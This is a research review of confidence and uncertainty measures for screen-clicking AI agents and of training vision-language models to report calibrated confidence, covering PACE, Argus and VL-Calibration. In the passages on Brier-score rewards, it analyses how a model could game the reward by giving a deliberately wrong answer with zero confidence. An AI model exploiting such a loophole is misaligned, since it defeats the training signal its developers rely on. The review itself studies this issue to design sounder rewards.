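Uncertainty in the hundreds digit matters more than uncertainty in the units digit. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by 384 pixels, while changing the units digit by one moves it by about 4. If the target's box runs from 490 to 520, a model that is uncertain between 502 and 508 will hit it either way, but uncertainty between 502 and 602 may mean the model is choosing between two controls.

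Averaging token probabilities over the whole reply can hide this kind of doubt. Suppose a 20-token reply has 14 formatting tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the hundreds digits of the x and y coordinates with 0.5 each, and four other digits with 0.9 each. The mean is 0.92, which hides the model's uncertainty about both hundreds digits.

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports such a gap in MAI-UI-8B, an open model trained to operate screens. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests professional software, the model's mean token probability was 0.94, but only 49% of its clicks hit the target. On the more ordinary interfaces of ScreenSpot-v2, the mean was 0.95 and the accuracy 94.5%. A developer who tested the model only on ordinary interfaces would have found that its token probability closely matched its accuracy, and would then have overestimated its accuracy on professional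 software by 45 points.

### Weighting each digit by its place value

Li and colleagues propose a score called Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE). It starts from the token entropy *H* of each digit, which is about 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely.

The weights come from a simple argument about distance. An error of one in a digit with place value *v* moves the click by *v* units, where *v* is 100, 10 or 1. If the risk of such an error grows in proportion to the digit's entropy, the expected displacement from that digit is proportional to *v* × *H*. Adding up these terms and dividing by the sum of the place values gives

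*U* = Σ *v*ⱼ *H*ⱼ / Σ *v*ⱼ

summed over the digits of both coordinates. PACE is −*U*, so that a higher score means more confidence. The hundreds digit gets 90% of the weight, the tens digit 9% and the units digit 1%. Li and colleagues call the argument a heuristic, since entropy does not measure how far apart the rival digits are.

In their two examples, EvoCUA-8B, another open screen model, clicks in the statistics program Stata, hitting its target once and missing once. The published averages are consistent with a single three-digit coordinate, and they imply the tens-digit entropies in the table below.

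| Digit | Place value | Entropy, correct click | Entropy, wrong click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 100 | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Tens | 10 | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Units | 1 | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain average | | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Place-weighted average | | 0.35 | 1.90 |

The weighted average for the correct click is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) / 111, or 0.35. For the wrong click it is (100 × 2.06 + 10 × 0.43 + 0.27) / 111, or 1.90. Place weighting therefore ranks the wrong click as more uncertain. The plain average ranks the correct click as more uncertain, because the model gave the ten possible units digits almost equal probability. Asking the model whether its click was right would not have distinguished the two cases, since it gave "correct" a probability of 0.98 in both.

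Because PACE scores each digit separately, it will treat some safe clicks near round numbers as doubtful. If a model splits its probability between 499 and 501, the two positions are only two units apart, but the hundreds digit is uncertain. A score based on the distance between sampled clicks would avoid this problem.

### How well PACE ranks clicks

The table gives AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for three open models. SafeGround is a method that measures how widely repeated clicks scatter over the screen.

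| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates itself from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Probability that its click is "correct" | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Entropy of the whole reply | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Scatter of ten sampled clicks (SafeGround) | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Digit entropy, plain average | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Digit entropy, place-weighted (PACE) | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

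All three models tended to rate their wrong clicks higher than their correct ones, so their self-ratings are worse than guessing. PACE has the highest AUROC in every column and needs no extra model calls, whereas SafeGround needs ten sampled clicks.

Most of PACE's advantage over the other scores comes from looking only at the digits. Place weighting adds 0.022 to the average AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro, and the gain of 0.010 for EvoCUA-8B could be due to chance. The weighting helps more on ScreenSpot-v2, where it raises AUROC by an average of 0.066 across eight models, but MAI-UI-8B's AUROC there is still only 0.596.

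The exact weights hardly matter as long as the hundreds digit gets most of the weight. The hundreds digit alone gave an average AUROC of 0.847 across the three models, compared with 0.851 for PACE. Weights fitted to the data (71% hundreds, 28% tens, 1% units) also gave 0.851. When Li and colleagues shuffled the weights among the digits, AUROC fell by more than four points.

If EvoCUA-8B declines the least confident half of its clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, it avoids 78.6% of its misses, but 19% of its remaining clicks still miss. On ScreenSpot-v2, declining the least confident 30% avoids 72.2% of the misses, compared with 59.5% for the plain average. The model hits 91% of the targets in that set, so most of the clicks it declines would have been right.

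High confidence was not always reliable either. UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a model trained for screen control, hit 63.5% of targets when it acted on only the most confident fifth of its clicks, but just 40.5% when it acted on only the most confident twentieth.

The clicks in these tests may also be easier than the benchmark as a whole, since the main analysis covers only replies with exactly three digit tokens on each axis. About 55% of EvoCUA-8B's scored clicks hit, compared with 35% on the full benchmark. The 55% estimate is derived from the best average accuracy that, according to Li and colleagues, a perfect uncertainty score could achieve by declining clicks.

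PACE depends on how a model formats coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL-32B writes positions in pixels, so the meaning of its leading digit changes with the screen, and place weighting lowered its AUROC by 0.012 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.025 on ScreenSpot-v2. CogAgent-9B merges several digits into one token, so there are no separate digits to weight. Li and colleagues recommend a plain average in such cases.

Even when coordinates have a fixed four-digit format, the choice of digit weights matters. On phone screens of 924 × 2100 pixels, the thousands digit can only be 0, 1 or 2 and is a weak predictor of whether a click will hit. Compared with the plain average, giving this digit the largest weight raised the AUROC of UI-TARS-1.5 by 0.020, while ignoring it raised AUROC by 0.061.

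### The Peak Sharpness Score

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already used the ordering of digits to measure uncertainty in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*. They argued that a model that has found its target should spread its remaining probability over neighbouring digits. If it writes "6", then "5" and "7" should be the next most likely digits, and "1" should be unlikely. Their Peak Sharpness Score is meant to reward a high, smooth peak at the digit that largely fixes the position, such as the 7 in 0.71.

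The score takes the values *v*₀ to *v*₉ that the model assigns to the ten digits and finds the highest value, *m*. It computes the average slope from *v*₀ up to the peak and from the peak down to *v*₉, weights each slope by the number of steps it covers, and multiplies the result by *m* and a constant. But an average slope multiplied by its number of steps is just the difference between its two ends. For a peak at any digit from 1 to 8, the published formula therefore reduces to

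*m* × (*m* − (*v*₀ + *v*₉) / 2)

The digits next to the peak have dropped out of the formula. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "6" and 0.4 to "7". The score is 0.36, and it would be the same if the 0.4 went to "2" instead. In practice the score measures little more than the height of the peak, so it doesn't distinguish doubt between neighbouring positions from doubt between distant ones, which was its purpose.

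Tao and colleagues compared the average scores of hits, near misses just outside the target box, and other misses on the original ScreenSpot set. For ShowUI-2B, a small screen model, the averages were 0.59, 0.54 and 0.40. For UGround-V1-2B, they were 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25. The standard deviations were around 0.3, so the scores of individual clicks overlapped heavily, and hits and near misses did not differ significantly. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model, the averages were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, so its score can't be used to tell hits from misses.

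Perplexity, a simpler measure that rises as the probabilities of the chosen tokens fall, followed a similar pattern. It averaged 1.12 for hits, 1.17 for near misses, 1.30 for clicks near the wrong icon and 1.33 for clicks near no icon.

A threshold on the Peak Sharpness Score would also depend on how the agent views the screen. When the researchers cropped each screenshot around the model's first click and asked the model again, scores rose for wrong clicks too. The average for UGround's more distant misses rose from 0.25 to 0.46, close to the 0.52 average for its hits on the full screen.

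Li and colleagues use the Peak Sharpness Score as a baseline and report AUROCs of 0.826, 0.718 and 0.824 for the three models in the table above. However, they describe it as the gap between the two most likely digits, which is not the formula that Tao and colleagues published. Li and colleagues' results therefore show that PACE outperforms the gap measure, but not how it compares with the original score.

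### Argus: 27 signals on the same clicks

PACE and the Peak Sharpness Score were each tested by their own developers, whereas Argus, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, compares existing methods. It covers 27 scores on four open models: the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and two models specialised in screen clicks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. The four datasets are the two ScreenSpot sets, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision-EG, which contains difficult desktop tasks.

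For each screenshot, the researchers recorded one click made with the most likely tokens, five sampled clicks, three clicks after rewording the instruction, and three after altering the image. They used a fifth of each dataset to train probes and fit other settings, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

The table shows the best AUROC within each family of methods on ScreenSpot-Pro.

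| Family | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | POINTS-GUI-G-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.873 | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among sampled clicks | 0.817 | 0.505 | 0.814 | 0.637 |
| Agreement with the first click, alone or with token probabilities | 0.865 | 0.741 | 0.837 | 0.780 |
| Attention | 0.846 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.779 |
| Hidden states | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.881 |
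| Stated confidence or self-evaluation | 0.682 | 0.654 | 0.582 | 0.620 |
| Reworded instruction or altered image | 0.734 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.614 |

Methods that read hidden states gave similar results for all four models, while the results of most other families varied from model to model. Hidden-state methods also had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by a negligible margin. The three exceptions were UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-v2 and on UI-Vision-EG, where combining token probabilities with agreement worked best, and the smaller Qwen model on UI-Vision-EG, where average token entropy led by 0.001.

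On ScreenSpot-Pro, agreement among samples predicted the larger Qwen model's misses no better than chance. A likely reason is that its five clicks usually landed together whether they hit or missed, and mostly tied scores give an AUROC near 0.5. Disagreement among the smaller model's clicks did help predict misses, so a developer who switched to the larger model could lose this signal without noticing.

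Only three of the five methods based on hidden states succeeded. Two of these are probes trained on labelled hits and misses. The third is the Mahalanobis distance minus the distance from a general background distribution. Across the 16 combinations, its AUROC ranged from 0.681 to 0.863, compared with 0.386 to 0.581 without the subtraction.

The other qualification is that the probes need labeled clicks for training, while token probabilities need no labels. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested each probe on clicks by the same model on the same dataset. They did not test probes on a different dataset, so their results don't show that a probe trained on office software would work in a design program.

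Simple combinations of scores did not reliably improve on the best single method. Averaging two standardised scores beat it in 19 of 64 attempts on the open models. Loosening the definition of a hit by 5 or 10 pixels did not change the best method for any pairing of model and dataset, which suggests that the results do not depend on clicks at the edge of the box.

Argus includes neither PACE nor the Peak Sharpness Score, and Li and colleagues tested no hidden-state methods. On ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on their three models, and the best hidden-state methods scored between 0.88 and 0.89 on the four models in Argus. No model appears in both comparisons, so it is unclear which would score higher on the same model. PACE is easier to use when token probabilities are available, because it requires no labelled clicks.

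### When a good method stays good

A developer would like to choose a scoring method once and keep using it. Kumar and colleagues therefore ranked the methods by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

For a fixed open model, the ranking of methods changed little between datasets, with an average correlation of 0.79. The correlation reached 0.97 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B between OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. Between different open models on the same dataset, the average was 0.69. Changing the software an agent works with therefore affects the choice of method less than changing the model does, but the probes and thresholds still have to be refitted.

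The pattern did not hold for closed models. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose providers give access to neither token probabilities nor hidden states, so they could use only the eight methods that need neither. The rankings of these eight methods for the larger Qwen model had an average correlation of 0.08 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.37) with their rankings for the closed models on the same datasets. Individual correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.88.

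A ranking of eight methods is noisy, but the small number does not explain the result, because Kumar and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 when they compared the open models with one another on the same eight methods. The closed models also correlated only weakly with each other, averaging 0.13 over all pairs of closed-model results. Developers who rely on a commercial service therefore need labelled clicks from that service to choose a method.

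### Stated confidence in closed models

Of the eight remaining methods, stated confidence was best in six of the 12 combinations and agreement was best in the other six. Agreement here is the share of five sampled clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the first. The table gives the best method and its AUROC for each combination.

| Dataset | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
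| ScreenSpot-v2 | Agreement, 0.798 | Stated, 0.648 | Stated, 0.966 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Agreement, 0.735 | Agreement, 0.731 | Stated, 0.856 |
| OSWorld-G | Stated, 0.770 | Agreement, 0.616 | Stated, 0.880 |
| UI-Vision-EG | Stated, 0.723 | Agreement, 0.651 | Agreement, 0.791 |

These results look much better than the self-ratings of the open models, but they vary by provider. Gemini's stated confidence did very well on three datasets. Claude's was close to chance on OSWorld-G and UI-Vision-EG, and even its best score on ScreenSpot-v2 was modest.

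Gemini's 0.966 on ScreenSpot-v2, the highest figure in the benchmark, comes from 273 clicks. The model stated high confidence for 125 of them, and 95% of those hit their targets. The other 148 had a confidence of zero, and only 2% hit. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the signal is real and not an artefact of the scoring.

That conclusion calls for caution. Gemini hit 44.7% of the targets on this easy set, about half the rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which suggests that something other than perception was going wrong. The researchers note that Gemini left out its confidence in about half of its replies and mixed two coordinate systems in about a tenth of its clicks. They say they recorded the omitted confidences as missing, but if some were counted as zero, the score would partly detect malformed replies, which a program can spot without any measure of doubt. A test on well-formed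 replies alone would settle the matter.

(HyperClick, another method, trains a model to state a confidence with each click instead of relying on what it learned elsewhere.)

### Detecting a miss and judging its size

AUROC treats all misses alike, although some are much larger than others. Kumar and colleagues measured the size of a miss as the distance from the click to the centre of the target, divided by the square root of the target's area. For an icon of 24 × 24 pixels, a click 48 pixels from the centre is a miss of size 2, and one 480 pixels away is a miss of size 20. Among the misses alone, they checked whether the scores ranked the largest ones first. They used a logarithm to keep a few enormous misses from dominating the result.

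The same method was best at both detecting misses and ranking them by size in only 2 of the 16 open-model combinations. Hidden-state methods were best at detecting misses in 13 combinations but best at ranking them in 4. In 11 combinations, the method that ranked misses best was one that compares several clicks or replies, such as measuring agreement between sampled clicks.

The difference probably comes from what each method measures. A probe learns from "hit" or "miss" labels, so its training doesn't distinguish small misses from large ones. Sampled clicks are positions on the screen. Wide scatter among them indicates uncertainty about which region holds the target, so any miss is likely to be large. In the closed models, the same method was best for both goals in 9 of 12 combinations, perhaps because there were only eight methods to choose from.

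Small misses are harder to catch than large ones. Tao and colleagues found that about a third of ShowUI-2B's misses on ScreenSpot were within a relative distance of 0.05 from the target's box, and that these had nearly the same scores as hits. In these cases the model has usually found the right control but placed the click badly, so its choice of leading digit is confident and correct.

PACE shows the same weakness, because it gives little weight to fine position. Li and colleagues found that, for EvoCUA-8B, PACE separated hits from misses of at least 150 pixels with an AUROC of 0.920, but its AUROC fell to 0.789 for misses under 50 pixels. The plain average did worse on the large misses (0.858) and better on the small ones (0.832). When the click and the centre of the target had the same hundreds digits, the tens digit was the most informative, with an AUROC of 0.812 compared with 0.746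 for the hundreds digit.

Developers should therefore choose a score based on what the agent will do with it. The best detector of misses is most useful for deciding whether to click, while the likely size of the error matters more for deciding how large an area to search again. Neither score measures how much harm a miss would do. A click that misses by 30 pixels and lands on "Delete" is worse than one that misses by 500 pixels and lands on an empty part of the window.

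### Newer models miss far less often

Newer models have since superseded all three closed models in Argus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model hits 92.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5 as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists several later Gemini models.

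Argus also tested the closed models under unfavourable conditions. Each got a single attempt without tools, to make the comparison with open models fair. GPT-5.4 hit 36.7% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets in this setting, but 85.4% when it could crop and enlarge the screenshot repeatedly. Claude received images at most 1568 pixels across, which removes much of the detail from a screenshot of professional software. The benchmark does not show whether misses caused by these limits are easier or harder to detect than those of an agent with a zoom tool.

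Published accuracy figures are hard to compare for similar reasons. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, a guide from the MAI-UI team, criticizes laboratories for rarely disclosing the coordinate system, image resolution and prompt they used to get their scores, or whether they used a zoom tool.

Higher accuracy also makes confidence harder to study, because it leaves fewer misses to examine. At 92.7% accuracy, a model misses about 115 of the 1,581 targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. A developer who sets aside a fifth of the targets to choose a threshold, as Kumar and colleagues did, will have about 23 misses to work with.

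## Does stated confidence track misreading, and can training improve it?

A model can state its confidence as a number beside its answer. When models chose where to click on a screen, this number tracked errors poorly for small open models but well for Gemini 3.1 Pro on most datasets. Researchers have tested stated confidence more broadly on questions about images, where most models state high confidence even when they are often wrong. Several groups have since trained models to state confidence that better matches their accuracy.

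### Stated confidence on image questions

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step about an image or video, give an answer and add a confidence from 0% to 100%. They compared three kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, learn mainly to carry out requests. Text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem in words before answering. Models of the third kind, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, also use images in their reasoning.

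The table covers two of the five test sets. MMMU-Pro contains questions about images from many academic subjects, and MathVision contains problems from mathematics competitions.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
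| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

Apart from o3, the models were overconfident at most confidence levels, so adding their ECE to their accuracy gives roughly their mean confidence. For GPT-4.1, the sum is 97% on both sets, although its accuracy differs by 22 points. The same pattern appears on VideoMMMU, a set of questions about educational videos. GPT-4.1 answered 75% of the perception questions correctly and 41% of those that applied a lesson to a new problem, but its mean confidence stayed at about 96% or 97%. A developer therefore could not use GPT-4.1's mean confidence to tell which material is hard.

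Reasoning in text improved calibration a little, partly because it raised accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of Kimi-VL had a lower ECE than the instruction-tuned version (0.433 compared with 0.492) and was 6.5 points more accurate, but the implied mean confidence was about 88% for both.

On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only three points more accurate than o1, but its ECE was about a fifth as large. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to o3's use of images during reasoning. They may be right, but the evidence comes from two models made by one company, which has not published how it trained them. Also, o4-mini was much less well calibrated than o3.

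Even o3 had an ECE of 0.242 on MathVista, another set of visual mathematics problems. All ten models scored between 42% and 50% there, despite large differences elsewhere, so the marking may have rejected some correct answers and made the models look more overconfident than they were.

### The same problem as text and as a picture

Errors on these tests can come from poor reasoning as well as misreading. IsoBench helps separate the two by presenting the same problem as an image and as text. For example, a mathematical function may appear as a plotted curve or as a formula.

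On the mathematics problems, Xuan and colleagues found that replacing formulas with pictures raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.353 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 0.007 to 0.111 for GPT-4.1. The underlying problems were the same, so most of the difference must come from reading the pictures. Qwen answered 60% of the picture versions correctly with a mean confidence of about 96%. That confidence suited the text versions but barely reflected the added risk of misreading.

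The gap was not universal. Across all of IsoBench, o3 was slightly better calibrated on pictures (0.037) than on text (0.081). On the games problems, most models were badly overconfident with both pictures and text.

The researchers also printed the whole question inside the image, which is closer to how a screen agent reads a dialog box. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini, and the instruction-tuned models had expected calibration errors above 0.4.

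Xuan and colleagues tested whether a two-round prompt could fix this. The model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description. It then solves the problem and states a final confidence that takes the first rating into account. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the picture versions of IsoBench, this reduced ECE from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, which accounts for about half of the reduction. Simply asking for the confidence in a second message, after the answer, gave an ECE of 0.402. The model was far too confident in all three cases, so prompting gives a modest improvement at best.

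### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A developer could use a calibration set to correct a model's constant overconfidence if its stated confidence were at least generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well stated confidence and token probabilities rank answers to multiple-choice questions about images. The token score was the probability of the chosen option's letter or number. The table gives AUROC on three general test sets, with the token score first and stated confidence second.

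| Model | MMBench | MMStar | ConBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.913 / 0.697 | 0.740 / 0.590 | 0.905 / 0.777 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.887 / 0.776 | 0.658 / 0.619 | 0.805 / 0.648 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.889 / 0.729 | 0.704 / 0.645 | 0.833 / 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.904 / 0.459 | 0.683 / 0.439 | 0.857 / 0.359 |

Token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did in all twelve cases. They also did much better on these multiple-choice questions than on the open-ended questions described earlier, perhaps because a single option letter can't be worded in different ways. On the harder MMMU-Pro, however, stated confidence did better, with InternVL3.5-8B scoring 0.704 with stated confidence and 0.503 with token probabilities.

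Qwen's worse-than-guessing results may partly reflect replies that omitted a confidence value, which Dang and colleagues recorded as 50%. The published figures imply that Qwen answered about 88% of MMBench correctly, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.12, but its ECE was 0.376. Its stated confidence values must therefore have been far too low, or many must have been missing.

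Dang and colleagues then combined both scores with their agreement and two measures of how concentrated the token probabilities were, using weights fitted on labelled examples. This improved calibration but changed ranking only slightly, and not always for the better. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConBench, AUROC was 0.844 with the combination and 0.857 with token probabilities alone. When token probabilities are available for multiple-choice questions, stated confidence seems to add little.

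These models are now old. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 newer ones on 200 text questions and scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worst at 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Given the gap between pictures and text on IsoBench, a good score on text may not carry over to images.

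### Teaching confidence with blurred objects

One way to train stated confidence is to show the model images of varying quality and teach it to state less when it can see less. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, use pairs of clean and noisy images for this purpose, with a reward based on confidence. An earlier method, Calibration through Semantic Perturbation, damages only the object that the question is about. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, build its training examples in four steps:

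1. A small language model picks out the key object in a question and its answer, such as a steak on a plate.
2. One vision program finds the object in the picture and another traces its outline.
3. The researchers choose a target confidence between 0% and 100% and add random noise inside the outline. The lower the target, the more noise they add. A target of 100% leaves the picture clean, and a target of 40% uses 60% of the maximum number of noise steps.
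4. The model sees the damaged picture, the question and the answer, and learns to state the target confidence.

The prompt is a question about how certain the model is of "the model's answer", worded as if another model had written it. Zhao and colleagues found that models rated an answer too highly when the prompt presented it as their own.

The second stage, after this fine-tuning, is preference optimisation, which makes a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one. The preferred reply is the target confidence, such as 80%, and the rejected reply is 100% minus the target, in this case 20%. At a target of 50% the two replies are identical, so this stage provides no training signal.

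Zhao and colleagues tested four open models on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and AMBER, which also covers attributes and relations. Calibration error (ECE) fell in all 20 combinations of model and test set, but often only slightly. The table shows ECE on two of the test sets before and after training. The adversarial part of POPE asks about absent objects that models are especially likely to report.

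| Model | POPE, adversarial | AMBER, attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.548 → 0.441 | 0.473 → 0.416 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.477 → 0.395 | 0.469 → 0.395 |
| InternVL2 | 0.185 → 0.129 | 0.250 → 0.225 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.379 → 0.240 | 0.395 → 0.288 |

Both Qwen models remained poorly calibrated after training. On the AMBER attribute questions, training reduced Qwen-VL's Brier score from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would score.

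The paper also reports large gains in "accuracy", by which it means how often the candidate answer with the highest stated confidence is the right one, not how often the model answers correctly. For Qwen2-VL on adversarial POPE, this figure rose from 4% to 72%. Guessing between yes and no would give about 50%, so the 4% probably reflects something other than poor judgement, such as counting equal confidence ratings as wrong.

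Placing the noise on the object seems to matter, because spreading it over the whole picture instead did not improve Qwen2-VL's calibration. Fine-tuning alone gave a moderate improvement, and preference optimisation alone gave almost none.

The main weakness is that the training labels depend only on the amount of noise, so a wrong answer about a clean picture still gets a confidence target of 100%. The model learns to report how visible the object is rather than how likely its answer is to be right. That could help an agent with a blurred digit, but it is less likely to help with two similar icons that are both sharp.

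### Rewards based on the Brier score

Other methods use correctness as the training signal, through reinforcement learning. The model produces several replies, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. To train confidence, the program subtracts from each reply's score the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The Brier score is the average of these squared differences.

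This penalty favours honest numbers. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term on the right does not depend on *c*, and the first is zero only when *c* equals *p*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the stated confidence is 0.7 and 0.30 if it is 1.

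If the penalty is used alone, a model can avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. RLCR, a method that Mehul Damani and colleagues developed for text models, therefore adds one point for a correct answer. If a model states its true chance of being correct, *p*, its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the expected reward is always highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

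### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Xiao and colleagues' VL-Calibration extends this reward to images. The model describes what it sees, then writes its reasoning and its answer. It rates the description and the reasoning separately, each from 0 to 10, and the program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1.

The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the seeing and reasoning scores, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which stays close to the lower score. If the model gives 0.2 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning, the harmonic mean is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.55. The lower figure is more sensible because an answer based on a misread image should not get high confidence, even if the reasoning is sound.

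The overall confidence has an obvious training target, namely whether the answer was right. The visual confidence has none, because nobody has labelled the descriptions as right or wrong. Xiao and colleagues estimate a target from two measurements:

- *D* is the effect of the image on the model's wording. The program hides a random 80% of the image patches and measures how much the probabilities for each token in the description change, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions (KL divergence).
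- *H* is the average token entropy of the description with the full image.

The visual certainty score is log *D* − log *H*. It is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the model generates its words with high confidence. The program standardises the scores within each training batch and converts them to values between 0 and 1.

This score has two limitations as a target. It is relative to the batch, so a description can get a high target in a batch where most descriptions are wrong. It is also a ratio, so very low entropy can make up for weak dependence on the image. A description with *D* = 2 and *H* = 0.5 scores 1.39, while one with *D* = 0.05 and *H* = 0.01 scores 1.61, even though hiding most of the image barely changes the second description. The second case resembles the blue orange, where language habits produce a confident answer.

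To check the score, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 image descriptions by Qwen3-VL-4B. The score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which makes it a useful but noisy target.

The full reward is

*R* = correct − 2(*c* − correct)² − 0.4(*v* − *s*)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0, *c* is the overall confidence, *v* is the visual confidence and *s* is the estimated visual certainty. A wrong answer with an overall confidence of 0.9 loses 1.62 points in the middle term, and one with a confidence of 0.1 loses 0.02. When an answer scores below average, training also penalises the visually uncertain words in the description by up to 10% more.

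Doubling the confidence penalty partly reopens the loophole. Ignoring the visual term, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right now has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.4, the expected reward is −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so there is no sign that models exploited this.

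Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly mathematics and science problems with images. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two confidences with visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
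| Full method, with extra penalties on uncertain words | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

RLCR is the fairest comparison because the untrained model was 21 points less accurate. The gain in accuracy alone would have removed much of that model's calibration error, even if its confidence had not changed. Compared with RLCR, the full method still reduced ECE by two fifths and ranked answers better. Asking for two numbers made no real difference until one of them had its own training target. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the full method reduced ECE from 0.401 to 0.071, compared with 0.171 for the strongest competing method.

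Results on individual benchmarks differ from the averages. On CLEVR, the untrained model had good calibration but near-random ranking. Training raised its AUROC from 0.517 to 0.797 but also slightly increased its ECE. On MMMU-Pro, the trained 4-billion-parameter model still had an ECE of 0.335, almost the same as the best competing method's.

Xiao and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 answers by hand. Training had lowered the model's confidence in many misreadings, but the most common cause of the remaining confident wrong answers was that the model had misperceived something or reported something that was not there.

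### Does the visual score depend on what the model wrote?

If a visual confidence rates the description, a false description should lower it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing one part of a model's reply, keeping the rest, and comparing the probabilities of the possible confidence ratings before and after the change.

Replacing the description had little effect on the ratings, and even less after training. The ratings barely moved in about 40% of cases with untrained Qwen3-VL-4B and in 82% to 90% with the VL-Calibration version. For the 8-billion-parameter models, that share rose less, from 64% to 73% before training to 70% to 79% after it.

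In a second test, the researchers hid the model's written reply from it just before it stated its confidence. Hiding up to three quarters of the reply lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the trained 4-billion-parameter model was 0.012 more confident without its reply than with it, whereas the untrained model was 0.043 less confident.

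Yang and colleagues also wrote pairs of replies that differed only in a single error, such as a wrong count, colour or position in the description. A good rating should be lower for the reply with the error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating fell by an average of 0.059 in the untrained model and 0.053 in the trained one across errors in the description, the reasoning and the answer. Errors in the description had the least effect.

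More than half of the trained model's replies contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but its confidence did not systematically fall after these phrases.

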